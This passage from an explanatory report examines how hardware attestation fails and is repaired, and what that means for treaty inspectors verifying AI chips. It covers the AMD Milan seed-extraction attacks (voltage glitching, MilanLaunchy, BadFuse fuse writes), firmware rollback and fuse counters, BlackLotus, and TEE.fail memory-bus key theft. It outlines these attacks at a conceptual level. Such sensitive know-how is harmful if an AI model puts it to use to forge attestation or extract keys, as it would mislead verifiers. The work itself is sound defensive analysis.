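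The team used the attack to extract endorsement keys from one processor in each of the three EPYC generations then on sale (Naples, Rome and Milan, which use AMD's Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 designs). Only Milan had versioned keys, and the team could compute that chip's key for every possible combination of firmware versions. The special equipment cost about $42. Preparing the Milan system took less than four hours, after which the attack took about 46 minutes on average.

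AMD could not stop the attack with an ordinary firmware update because it didn't rely on a firmware bug. Trusting the data centre's staff doesn't protect a customer either. Buhren and colleagues point out that an attacker can extract a key from a different chip in their own laboratory and use it against remote machines without touching them.

The 2021 team proposed replacing the version number in the key calculation with a hash of the firmware. An attacker's firmware would then get its own key, which AMD would never certify. However, even an update unrelated to security would change the key, and newer firmware could no longer compute the older keys.

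### The 2026 software attack

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered the seed from Milan processors without physical access. They used EPYC 7413 processors on a TYAN server motherboard and rewrote the flash chip through the board's remote management controller. The attack requires full administrative control of the server, but SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a hostile cloud company with that control.

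The researchers first had to run their own code on the secure processor, using an attack they call MilanLaunchy. AMD had encrypted some of Milan's firmware and then signed the encrypted version. The signature showed that the encrypted file was unaltered, but not that it would decrypt to AMD's code. An attacker who could interfere with the decryption key could therefore make the chip run different code.

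AMD had published a brief disclosure of this flaw in 2021. It stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the bootloader's version number. The flaw is in the boot ROM and will remain for as long as the chips are in use, so an attacker can still put the old firmware back and exploit it. But Shen and Qin found that AMD's response was effective against MilanLaunchy on its own, because the attacker gets only the keys for the lowest bootloader version, and a verifier who requires a newer version will reject them.

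The second attack, BadFuse, gets from there to the seed. When the chip starts, the boot ROM reads the seed from the fuses and then locks them, so later code reads only zeros. Shen and Qin confirmed that this lock works, but it doesn't cover the separate part of the chip that writes to the fuses. The bootloader can use this part because computer makers sometimes need to record in the fuses whose firmware the chip should accept, and nothing stopped it from writing to the seed as well.

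The researchers found two ways to get the seed by writing to the fuses. One uses an undocumented feature that lets the fuses specify a public key for the boot ROM to trust instead of AMD's. An attacker who writes their own key there can sign firmware with version number 255 and obtain the start of the chain, as in the 2021 attack.

The other way recovers the seed one bit at a time. Blowing a fuse permanently changes a 0 to a 1. The attacker can't read the bit but can blow its fuse and see whether the chip's attestation key changes. If it does, the bit was 0, and if it doesn't, the bit was already 1. Milan has error checks that could have stopped the chip from starting with an altered seed, but they were switched off.

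Both methods change the chip permanently. The second leaves every bit of the seed set to 1, so the chip can no longer produce the keys that AMD certifies, although the attacker can still produce them elsewhere. An inspector who could test the chip on trusted equipment might notice this. The voltage attack doesn't require any change to the fuses, so the same test might not detect it.

With the seed, an attacker can forge valid reports for any firmware version, including versions that don't exist yet. Such a forgery is more plausible because, according to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), customers can fetch certificates before AMD releases the matching firmware, so that they can upgrade without delay. AMD's certificate server rejects version numbers above the latest it recognises, but a forged report could still list a version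 containing a fix before any real machine had installed it.

Shen and Qin demonstrated the full attack only on Milan. In the Zen 4 and Zen 5 generations, AMD also checks a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks MilanLaunchy. Shen and Qin don't show whether the fuses in those chips are write-protected. If they aren't, another flaw that let an attacker run code on the secure processor could expose the seed there too.

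### The proposed fixes

Shen and Qin suggest removing the feature that lets the fuses replace AMD's public key, or making the attestation key depend on which public key the chip used to check its firmware. They also consider the 2021 team's idea of using a hash of the firmware. Any of these would stop an attacker from getting the seed by signing their own firmware as version 255.

They would not stop the attack that recovers the seed bit by bit. An attacker who has the seed itself can repeat whatever calculation the chip does, because the firmware and AMD's public key are not secret. To prevent this, Shen and Qin propose either locking the seed against writes in hardware or switching on the error checks so that the chip stops before the attacker has changed many bits.

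Most of these fixes could only protect future chips, because AMD can't change a boot ROM or add a hardware lock after manufacture. It might be able to switch on the error checks in existing chips, but it isn't clear how. Even that wouldn't protect a chip whose seed somebody had already copied.

### Is AMD's answer good enough?

Shen and Qin print AMD's reply to their report on BadFuse. In it, AMD says that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket", because the attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. AMD's public notice, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021 and that is not possible on newer firmware. The notice doesn't mention BadFuse.

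AMD is right that BadFuse needs another attack to get started, and that MilanLaunchy doesn't work on a machine while it is running the newer firmware. But the operator chooses the firmware, so it can install the old version, extract the seed, and then sign reports that list the newest version. The verifier can't exclude these reports by raising the minimum version, the only protection AMD offered it in its 2021 response.

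Versioned keys were meant to handle this situation. In 2019, an operator could go back to firmware with a known flaw and obtain a key that remained valid after the update. According to Shen and Qin, AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP emphasises that the new design prevents such rollback attacks. If a known flaw in old firmware is enough to defeat the design, it has failed at its main task. AMD's argument is much weaker because Milan chips still load the old bootloader.

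AMD could more reasonably say that it has few options, since it can't replace the seed in a chip already in a customer's server. But it could still warn customers that a Milan report no longer proves which firmware the machine is running. It has sometimes done more than its rules require. In December 2025 it released extra protections for Milan and later chips against an attack on the secure processor that needed physical access, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says the attack was outside what SEV-SNP is designed to resist.

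By early October 2026 there seemed to be no AMD bulletin about BadFuse, no certificate revocation because of it, and no independent replication. The evidence that the seed's fuses accept writes therefore comes only from Shen and Qin, but they have published their code, so other researchers can test the claim. The rest of their account is better supported, because the 2021 team had already taken the versioned-key secrets from a Milan chip and described the same hash chain. Asad and colleagues treat the extraction as demonstrated but did not repeat it.

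### What a verifier can do about Milan chips

AMD's revocation lists are badly suited to blocking a single chip. A standard list identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number. AMD gives every certificate for a versioned key the serial number zero, so an entry for zero would match every chip in the product line. AMD could revoke the intermediate key that signs these certificates, but this would also cut off every uncompromised Milan machine.

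AMD creates each certificate on request, so it could refuse to issue any more for a chip whose seed had leaked. But anyone who had saved a certificate could keep using it until it expired, and these certificates are valid for seven years. The verifier would do better to keep its own list of compromised chips, using the hardware identifier in each certificate.

A revocation list can only include chips known to be compromised. An operator that has extracted a chip's seed is unlikely to announce it, so the verifier has to decide whether to trust Milan chips in general. A cloud customer might keep using them because it trusts the cloud company not to attack its own servers, although attestation was meant to make that trust unnecessary.

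Changing to another kind of key wouldn't help either. AMD lets cloud companies load their own key into the chip and sign reports with it, but the versioned key protects the channel used to load it, so an attacker with the seed could presumably intercept the loaded key.

Treaty inspectors could not assume that the operator was honest, so they would have to replace Milan processors or find other evidence of what the processors were running. AMD can certify a chip's key for firmware that it releases years after making the chip, so it has almost certainly kept the seed or something equivalent. The inspected state would therefore worry that someone could obtain AMD's copy and sign reports that appeared to come from the state's chips.

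Versioned keys are still useful where the seed is safe. XCA's *Mior* (2026), one of a series of attacks on the connections inside AMD's processors, forges SEV-SNP reports without stealing the seed. It diverts the secure processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls, so the start-up checks pass even though important memory protections were never set up. If AMD can fix this in firmware, verifiers can demand the fixed version, although an attacker with a Milan chip's seed could still sign a report that falsely lists that version.

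## What stops a patched chip from being returned to old firmware?

Many machines have nothing to stop a patched chip from being returned to old firmware. Shen and Qin could attack Milan processors in 2026 because the chips would still run a bootloader that AMD had replaced in 2021. To prevent this, a chip needs a record of the oldest firmware version it may run, stored where an attacker can't change it. Some makers let old firmware run and rely on the attestation report to show that it is running. Refusing old firmware protects better against attackers, but a faulty update can then disable a machine permanently.

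### Why an old signature stays valid

A maker's signature on a firmware image remains valid even after someone finds a flaw in the image, because neither the image nor the signature has changed. A chip that checks only the signature will therefore still accept the old firmware. The maker can announce that the image is dangerous, but the boot code can't check for announcements because it runs before the machine has a network connection. An expiry date wouldn't help much either, because whoever controls the machine can usually set its clock.

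### Counting with fuses

One solution is to record the minimum version in fuses. Each image carries a version number, and the signature covers the number so that nobody can raise it. When the chip starts, the boot code counts the blown fuses and rejects any image with a lower number. An update that fixes a serious flaw raises the version number by one and blows one more fuse after it has started.

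Suppose a chip has 16 fuses for this purpose and five are blown. The owner replaces firmware version 5 with version 6. The boot code accepts version 6 because 6 is more than 5, and version 6 then blows the sixth fuse. If somebody puts version 5 back, the boot code stops because 5 is less than 6.

Sixteen fuses can only count to 16, while 16 ordinary bits can hold any number up to 65,535. Fuses can't count in binary because that sometimes means changing a 1 back to a 0, and a blown fuse can't be restored. Going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would mean restoring two. Makers also have to allow for fuses that fail. Shen and Qin found that AMD records critical one-bit settings in three separate places. With three copies of each fuse, 16 fuses could count only to five.

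A maker that raised the number twice a year would use up 16 fuses in eight years. It could still release fixes after that, but it couldn't stop anyone from reinstalling version 16. It would do better to save the fuses for serious flaws, although attackers could then bring back minor flaws by reinstalling older firmware.

The owner also can't undo a bad update. If version 6 crashes under heavy load, the chip still won't accept version 5. The maker could sign version 5's code again as version 6, but this would bring back the flaw that the update fixed. The maker could instead wait a few weeks before blowing the fuse, to see whether the update works, but an attacker could reinstall version 5 during that time.

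A counter doesn't help if the boot code itself accepts forged firmware, because the forger chooses the version number. Researchers used version number 255 in the 2021 voltage attack on AMD's chips, which would have passed any counter. But a counter might well have stopped MilanLaunchy, which needs an old bootloader with a genuine AMD signature. According to Shen and Qin, Milan has no rollback protection for its bootloader.

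Fuses can also revoke a signing key, which blocks every image signed with it. Shen and Qin's list of Milan's fuses includes settings for revoking public keys. Revoking a key uses few fuses, but the maker must re-sign any firmware it still wants the chip to run.

### Refusing old firmware or reporting it

A chip that rejects old firmware protects owners who never look at an attestation report. Shen and Qin warn that a dishonest supplier could use MilanLaunchy to plant code on servers whose owners don't use SEV-SNP. A supplier could do the same to workstations with some Threadripper PRO processors, which have the same flawed boot ROM but no versioned keys. The machine would start normally, so the owner would have little reason to suspect anything. AMD recommends rewriting the flash chip with an official image.

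If the chip only reports its version, the owner can go back to older firmware when an update causes trouble. Reporting is also easier for the maker, which can raise the minimum version or correct a mistake by publishing new data. Intel's mistake over recovery 19 gave some patched machines a worse attestation result, but they kept working. A similar mistake with fuses could have left customers with machines that wouldn't start.

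A remote verifier needs the report whether or not the chip has a fuse counter, because the counter has no effect on a machine whose owner never installed the update. But the counter does provide evidence about the time between reports. Without one, an operator can run new firmware on Monday, old firmware on Tuesday and new firmware again on Wednesday. The Monday and Wednesday reports would both be true, but neither would show Tuesday's rollback.

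AMD had to rely on attestation reports to reveal rollbacks when it fixed CVE-2024-56161, a flaw that let administrators load malicious microcode. Shen and Qin explain that the attack, EntrySign, exploits weak cryptography in the processor's check on microcode updates. A server loads its microcode from the BIOS image when it starts, so the operator can restore an older image after installing the fix. A remote customer can't prevent this and has to check the attestation report for the fixed version.

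NVIDIA's signed reference values for GPU firmware raise the same problem. If the file for an old version still has a valid signature, matching it shows only that NVIDIA once released that firmware, so the verifier also has to decide which versions to accept.

### Windows Downdate

Attackers can use old software in the same way on ordinary computers. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, Alon Leviev of SafeBreach Labs showed that his tool, Windows Downdate, could take over the Windows Update process and use it to install older versions of important system files. SecurityWeek's *Windows Update Flaws Allow Undetectable Downgrade Attacks* reports his warning that this made the term "fully patched" meaningless.

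An attacker with administrator rights could use the old files to bring back flaws in virtualization-based security (VBS) and get at the data it keeps separate from the rest of Windows. Microsoft had no fix ready when the flaw became public. It released an optional one on 13 August, according to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Kernel Mode Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability*. It completed its fixes on 8 July 2025, according to NVD's *CVE 2024 21302*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

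Microsoft ended up using both refusal and reporting. Its *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024) describes a default policy that blocks old VBS files while Windows is running but lets the owner uninstall an update. Administrators can add a stricter policy and lock it into the computer's firmware, and reformatting the disk doesn't remove the lock. If someone then removes the policy or replaces it with an older one, the computer won't start and shows no error message.

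The computer's TPM also records which policy version Windows loaded. Microsoft's attestation services check this record and won't report the machine as healthy if the version is too old.

Some newer versions of Windows also tie the encryption keys for VBS data to the policy version, so an attacker who restores both the old files and the old policy can't decrypt the data. Microsoft still lets owners undo a bad update by going back one version without losing their data, unless they have applied the stricter policy. A fuse counter could also allow this by staying one version behind, but each flaw would then remain exploitable until the update after the one that fixed it.

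### Microsoft's unfinished revocation

Microsoft has had more trouble blocking old versions of the Windows boot manager, the program that starts Windows. On a PC with Secure Boot, the firmware checks the boot manager's signature against a list of trusted certificates and a list of forbidden ones. In 2023, researchers discovered BlackLotus, malware that got past this check by using old, flawed boot managers that Microsoft had signed. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw in newer versions, but PCs still accepted the old ones.

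Microsoft first tried to block the vulnerable boot managers individually, then in April 2024 switched to blocking the 2011 certificate they were all signed under. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) tells administrators to add a new certificate from 2023 to the trusted list, install a boot manager signed under it, and only then block the old certificate. Windows enforces this order because a PC that blocked the old certificate first would have no boot manager it could run.

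The last step stores a minimum version number in the firmware. The new boot manager stops if its own version number is below this minimum. This resembles a fuse counter, but the boot manager itself does the check, and the vulnerable versions don't have it. The minimum therefore protects a PC only if the firmware also forbids the 2011 certificate.

Unlike a blown fuse, these settings can be undone. Someone with access to the firmware menu can turn off Secure Boot and reset the lists. Windows Latest's *Microsoft reveals what happens to Windows 11 PCs if you ignore the* (2026), an account of a question session with Microsoft engineers, confirms that clearing the forbidden list lets old boot managers run again. This helps an owner whose PC won't start, but it also means the protection works only against malicious software, not against the owner.

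More than three years after the first instructions appeared, Microsoft still leaves the revocation to administrators. Its guide says Windows will eventually forbid the old certificate automatically, but the June 2026 version gives no date. In February, Microsoft (2026) told customers it had no immediate plan to do so, because some PCs start from a network or an external drive that may still have an old boot manager. In March, an employee answering questions for Microsoft (2026) said forbidding the 2011 certificates now would completely break Windows. That claim seems too strong for the boot manager's certificate alone, since Microsoft's guide explains how to forbid it safely.

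Microsoft has reasons to be careful. The firmware on some PCs fails to apply the changes, and Microsoft blocked them on Arm-based PCs with faulty Qualcomm firmware. Some VMware virtual machines could not start after the changes.

The old certificate's expiry, which Microsoft dates to 19 October 2026, won't solve the problem because PCs will still accept boot managers after it expires. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) explains that a PC without the new certificates still starts normally but stops receiving new protections for the start-up process. Microsoft was still distributing the new certificates with its update of 13 October, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *26H2初の月例更新で何が変わる？* (2026).

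Attackers have exploited the delay. According to UA.News' *BlackX bootkit bypassed Secure Boot on fully updated Windows*, relaying an Ars Technica report, malware called BlackX infected organisations that had installed Microsoft's updates but had not forbidden the old certificate. It used a boot manager flaw that Microsoft had fixed in 2022. A researcher at Kaspersky, the security company that found the infections, said administrators rarely do anything more after installing an update, and Microsoft's instructions were hard to find.

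### Irreversible updates under a treaty

Settings that the owner can reset would be of little use to treaty inspectors, because the owner is the party they need to stop. Inspectors would have to rely on the chip's reports to detect a reset, and each report covers only the moment when the chip makes it. Fuses would suit inspectors better because they cannot be reset, but the state that runs the chips might object, since whoever writes the updates could then disable its hardware.

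For instance, an update could blow all 16 fuses at once, by mistake or on purpose. The chip would then reject all firmware numbered below 16. If the chip's maker refused to sign an image with that number, perhaps because it is in a rival state, the chip would be useless. AMD's chips already allow a milder form of this lockout. Shen and Qin describe an option that uses fuses to tie a processor permanently to one computer maker's firmware, so that it won't work on another maker's motherboard. Most motherboard makers leave this option off.

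The state would therefore have good reason to inspect each update and to insist on giving consent before anyone installs it. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification features built into chips. They also suggest requiring approval from several parties before anyone uses a verification tool to enforce an agreement. An update that can disable a chip should probably need the same approval, whatever its stated purpose.

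But a state that was exploiting a flaw could use the inspection to delay the fix. The parties could limit this by agreeing on a deadline in advance and by having the state install the new firmware before blowing the fuse. After the installation, inspectors would accept only reports that showed the new version. If the firmware worked for an agreed period, the state would let it blow the fuse. Until then, the state could still return to the old firmware between reports.

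A trial on some of the chips would catch the worst mistakes but could miss rarer ones. If an update disabled one chip in 100 at random, a trial on 100 chips would have a 37 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. The state would need to test about 300 chips to cut that chance to 5 per cent. No trial would reliably find code that disabled the chips at a later date, so the state would also want to read the update's source code and confirm that the signed image came from it.

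If the state still refused the update, its chips would keep working, but inspectors could no longer rely on the chips' reports. Baker and colleagues accept that insecure AI chips may have to be replaced.

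## What can be done when a key is stolen by physical access?

Updates and version counters help when old firmware leaks keys and new firmware doesn't. In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues announced that they had extracted keys from Intel servers running the newest firmware. Their attack, TEE.fail, records the traffic between the processor and its memory, and no update can fix the weakness it exploits. Verifiers can still reject a stolen key once they know it was stolen. Owners can also give a machine new keys and guard it better, but under a treaty the owner may be the one who stole the key.

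### How encrypted memory gave the keys away

A server keeps most of its data in memory modules outside the processor, so the processor encrypts protected data before sending it there. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that current server chips encrypt deterministically. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext (encrypted data) is the same both times, unless the encryption key has changed.

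Suppose a program stores answers at one address, where the processor always encrypts "yes" as 71 and "no" as 26. Somebody who watches the traffic and learns from one known answer that 71 means "yes" can read every later answer without the encryption key.

Intel's signing software handles different data depending on secret numbers, so repeated ciphertexts revealed those numbers. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature to get a key. Their equipment cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000.

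Two other attacks published a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. Intel describes WireTap as a passive attack that reads ciphertext. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes TEE.fail as an extension of WireTap to DDR5, the newer memory used with fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. Battering RAM is an active attack that makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can read and change protected data. Intel accepts that attackers could use either DDR4 attack to get attestation keys.

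AMD's chips also encrypt memory deterministically, and the researchers took signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor. They did not report taking an AMD attestation key. An attestation report from such a virtual machine could therefore be accurate while an attacker was reading the data inside it.

Attackers can also skip attestation on Intel machines. The researchers took a private key from a Secret Network enclave and used it to get the network's master key, which the SGX.Fail team had obtained in a different way in 2022. Revoking the server's attestation key would not have made that master key secret again.

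### Why TCB recovery doesn't help

After Foreshadow, verifiers could exclude stolen keys by refusing reports from unpatched machines. TEE.fail extracted keys from machines running the newest version. Intel had no safer version to offer, so a verifier that refused this one would have refused every uncompromised machine too.

A recovery carried out for an unrelated flaw would still limit the damage from a stolen key. Intel's keys change with the version number, so a thief who took a key in March could not use it with verifiers that required a version released in May. The thief would need access to the machine again to steal the new key, which would stop a previous owner but not the current one. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the attack time at about 15 minutes for TEE.fail and under 45 minutes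 for WireTap.

Attacking 10,000 servers at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or about ten days with ten sets of equipment running day and night. Opening the servers and installing the equipment would take more time. Having to repeat the theft for every chip is a serious obstacle for a hobbyist, but probably not for a state that owns the servers.

### Memory protection in 2026

Intel once sold SGX processors for ordinary PCs that resisted this kind of attack. Their memory encryption changed with every write, so the same data produced a different ciphertext each time. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up this protection to increase the memory it could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB.

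Server chips with the same protection don't seem to be on sale yet. The April 2026 edition of a technical paper by Intel (2026) still describes the deterministic method, AES-XTS, along with an optional integrity mode in which the processor stores a short check value with each piece of data to detect changes. Intel offers this mode on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, and says it gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

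The integrity mode doesn't hide repeated ciphertexts, so it would not stop an attacker who only watches. It also takes up space that the memory uses to correct errors, which makes the server less reliable. Sakurai considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026.

### The forged-report bot

When Intel revoked the certificates behind the researchers' forged-report bot, it asked verifiers to make sure their copies of the revocation lists dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, 12 days after the public announcement of TEE.fail.

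This was an unusually easy case, because the researchers had announced what they were doing. A real thief would send forged reports only to the people they wanted to deceive. Intel can revoke a key only after somebody notices the theft or misuse. It asks anyone who suspects misuse of a genuine key to tell its security team, but the recipient of a forged report has little reason to suspect anything, because the report passes every check. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence of criminals using the attack. This is only mildly reassuring, since a careful thief would leave little evidence.

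NVIDIA's online certificate checks avoid the problem of old copies, so a revocation should take effect at the next check. But the certificate to revoke after TEE.fail was the Intel processor's, not the GPU's, because the researchers had passed NVIDIA's attestation with a genuine report from a GPU whose key was safe. Revoking that GPU's certificate would have cut off a sound GPU, and the attackers could have used another one.

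### Detecting a copied key

A thief who copies a key also has to use the identity of the chip it came from, so a verifier could record each identifier and look for reports that one machine could not have made.

One sign of a stolen key would be the same identity appearing in two places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if a verifier sends a fresh random number and gets a signed reply within 20 milliseconds, the signer is at most 2,000 km away. If two verifiers 5,000 km apart both get replies that fast under one identity, there must be two signers. Receiving many reports at once would not prove theft, because one server can run many protected virtual machines.

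Another sign would be reports of more work than the hardware could do. Suppose a server has eight GPUs, each capable of at most 10^15 operations per second. Together they could do about 6.9 × 10^20 operations in a day. If the day's reports add up to 10^21, some of that work happened elsewhere. This check could expose a company that sold more protected computing than its machines could provide.

Inspectors could also watch for reports from a chip they knew was off, for example because they had sealed it in a crate for shipping. Any report that answered a new random number while the chip was in the crate would be a forgery.

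A state that had copied its own chips' keys could avoid all of these checks. It would know which chips were off, it could sign from the same building, and it would probably want to report less work than the chips had done. To catch it, inspectors would need evidence that doesn't come from the chips, such as readings from the power meters that Baker and colleagues include in their layers of verification. If the reports for a hall of servers showed a week of light work while the meter showed full load, the inspectors would not know that anybody had stolen a key, but they would have good reason to ask for a visit.

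### Giving a machine a new identity

After TEE.fail, a user named Elod asked on Intel's support forum what an owner should do about a leaked Provisioning Certification Key (*How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*). Elod also asked whether an owner could trust a server again after re-provisioning it, inspecting it and locking it away.

Owners of many Intel servers seem to be able to replace a stolen key. According to Intel's manual for multi-processor servers, the processors generate random platform keys when somebody first assembles and starts the machine. The Provisioning Certification Key derives from these platform keys. A factory reset in the BIOS deletes the platform keys, and the processors generate new ones at the next start. The owner then registers the machine with Intel again, and Intel checks that the processors are genuine and in good standing before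 it certifies the new key.

The reset creates new random platform keys, so the thief can't compute the new key from the old one. But anything an enclave saved under the old platform keys becomes unreadable, so the owner has to move that data before the reset. The reset also doesn't cancel a certificate that Intel has already signed. Someone still has to get Intel to revoke it, or the thief can keep using the old identity while the real machine uses the new one.

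Intel can also exclude a processor permanently. Each processor has its own registration key, which depends on a secret in the hardware, and Intel's service refuses to register a machine if Intel has revoked the certificate for any processor in it. Permanent exclusion would be the right response if somebody had stolen the hardware secret itself. After a theft like TEE.fail it would be excessive, because the processor could otherwise still be used for attestation.

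The new identity isn't secret from Intel. During registration the machine encrypts its platform keys and sends them to Intel, which uses them to compute the public key it certifies. Intel could presumably compute the private key the same way, so a state that reset thousands of servers after a theft would be giving a foreign company what it needed to forge those servers' reports.

AMD offers less, because nobody can replace the seed behind a chip's own attestation key. According to Sakurai, AMD supplies the loadable signing key only to cloud companies registered with it, and the chip's identifier stays the same. NVIDIA does not seem to have published any way to give a GPU a new identity after its key is stolen, so the owner would probably have to replace the GPU.

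### Second-hand chips

Elod also worried that a processor's previous owner might have taken its keys months or years before selling it. The theft would leave no sign in the buyer's records, and the seller could wait to use the keys until people trusted the buyer's machine.

Sakurai suggests that organisations reset machines when they put them into service, for example with Intel's factory reset. Resetting a used Intel server gives the buyer keys that the seller has never had. The seller may still hold the old key, but it no longer matches the buyer's machine, so the risk is to verifiers that accept reports from any genuine Intel processor.

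A reset doesn't help if the seller extracted a secret from the processor. The new platform keys are stored on the motherboard, encrypted under a key derived from the processor's hardware secret. Someone who has that secret and can copy the stored data might be able to decrypt the platform keys. The seller of a used AMD Milan processor may have its root seed, so a careful buyer would avoid these chips for any job that depends on attestation. A buyer of a used NVIDIA GPU can check that NVIDIA hasn't revoked its certificate, but it isn't clear what else they could do to make sure its key hasn't been stolen.

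### The makers' position

AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position on the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks. It declined to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and pointed out that it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021.

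This is a reasonable position for cloud computing. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres, and argues that an attack there would involve many people, any of whom might talk. It also quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who thinks it was a mistake to promise customers that they need not trust the company hosting their data. She thinks the technology's purpose is to make it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over data.

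But an attestation report doesn't show that the machine is in such a building. Flashbots, a company that develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, notes that a report looks the same whether the server is in a large data centre or a garage. Chuang and colleagues found many applications that used the technology so that they wouldn't have to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone with a valid report join, so the operator could be the attacker.

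Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues drew attention to this dependence on trusted cloud providers in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), four months before TEE.fail. According to Sakurai, they recommended that cloud companies keep lists of acceptable processors. After the attacks, the networks that published a response either added such controls or already had them, according to the Ritual developer's review.

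Intel's answer is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) propose a format for it in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. A verifier compares the machine's identifier in the endorsement with the one in the attestation evidence. A thief who attacks a server at home can still forge reports from that server, but can't pass it off as one of Google's. Intel has started to release the tools. According to Benny_Intel's post on Intel's forum, *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, the first version of the generator extracts the identifiers that go into endorsements.

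A factory reset would not stop a thief from presenting the old endorsement together with a report signed by the old key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that a reset would make old endorsements invalid because it changes the machine's identifier, but this holds only for the real machine. Bronk and colleagues note that an endorsement has no built-in means of revocation, so its expiry date is the only limit that always applies. Intel's generator sets this to five years unless the owner chooses otherwise. Verifiers would therefore need Intel to revoke the old certificate or the owner to supply an up-to-date list. Sakurai's proposal includes such a list, partly because an owner can withdraw its approval faster than a chip maker can.

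### When the owner is the party under inspection

All of these measures rely on an owner who wants to keep attackers out. Under a treaty, the state that owns the machines could endorse them and then extract their keys in its own building. The endorsement would correctly identify the machines as the state's, but inspectors could not use it to determine whether the keys were safe.

However, Bronk and colleagues allow someone other than the owner to sign the endorsement. Inspectors could therefore watch a factory reset, check that nobody had added equipment to the memory connections, seal the server, and only then endorse its new identity. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a blockchain project, already does something similar. Sakurai describes its shared register of chips and their locations, which is run by organisations that don't trust each other. They add a machine by majority vote after measures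 such as a visit by members.

Sakurai considers this expensive compared with letting each organisation vouch for its own machines, and the Ritual developer doubts that human checks of individual processors can work on a large scale. A treaty might cover fewer sites than a cloud market, and the states could afford inspectors. Keeping every server sealed or under observation afterwards would be harder. If the state could open a server unobserved for even an hour, the inspectors would have to assume that the state had the new key, and carry out another reset.

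## Is evidence signed before a compromise was discovered still valid?

A factory reset gives a server a sound key, but inspectors may already hold years of reports that the server signed with its old one. Those reports still matter because a training run that broke the treaty before the reset is still a violation. A report is good evidence only if nobody could have copied the key before the chip signed the report. Inspectors will rarely be sure of that for every report, so they need to know which ones to doubt and how else to check them.

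### Four dates

The value of an attestation report depends on when an attacker could first have stolen the key, when the chip signed the report, when the flaw was discovered, and when the maker revoked the key.

Suppose a firmware update on 1 March contains a flaw that exposes a chip's attestation key. Researchers find the flaw on 1 September, and the maker revokes the key on 1 October. In November, inspectors review five reports, all with valid signatures.

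| Date in the report | Date the inspectors received it | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | 10 February | Sound |
| 10 June | 10 June | Doubtful |
| 10 September | 10 September | Doubtful |
| 10 February | 5 November | Worthless |
| 5 November | 5 November | Worthless |

Nobody could have stolen the key by February, so the first report is sound. The June and September reports may well be true, but a thief could have signed either of them. The fourth report is also dated February, but the inspectors first saw it in November, so anyone with the key could have backdated it. Including a nonce from February wouldn't help, because it proves only that the report was signed at some point after the nonce was issued. The last report arrived after the revocation, so the verifier would reject it.

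A signature isn't trustworthy just because the chip made it before the compromise was discovered, since the key was no safer the day before the discovery than the day after. The discovery still matters, because more people may then learn how to steal the key and because inspectors who keep accepting reports know they are taking a risk.

### When could somebody first have had the key?

With ROCA, the earliest date the key could have been compromised is the day the chip generated it, because the key was weak from the start. Inspectors could not use the October 2017 announcement as that date, since somebody else may have found the flaw earlier.

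The Foreshadow flaw was in Intel's processors when Intel sold them, so the first date is the day of sale. A machine that received a new key after the 2018 patch got a new first date, and its later reports looked sound. The SGAxe attack of 2020 then made many of those reports doubtful. Inspectors may therefore have to downgrade a report years after they accepted it.

The date of a physical key theft is usually unknown, because the thief needs only one short period alone with the server. Inspections can narrow it down. If inspectors find a server's seals intact on 1 March and broken on 1 June, the theft happened after 1 March, and reports signed before then are still sound. More frequent inspections would leave fewer reports in doubt.

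A sensor can also record when it was compromised. In *CoCIM Data Authentication*, Brotz (2019) describes monitoring equipment from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The equipment's enclosure destroys the private key when it detects tampering. If this works, the signed data stop on the day somebody opens the enclosure. AI servers don't have this protection yet, and Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that still needs to be designed and manufactured.

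### Invalidity dates

A revocation list gives the date the issuer revoked each certificate. RFC 5280, the IETF standard for these lists, lets the issuer add an earlier invalidity date. The definition in an older edition of the standard, quoted in /n software's *TElInvalidityDateCRLExtension class*, covers the date of a known or suspected compromise. In the example, the maker would enter 1 October as the revocation date and 1 March as the invalidity date.

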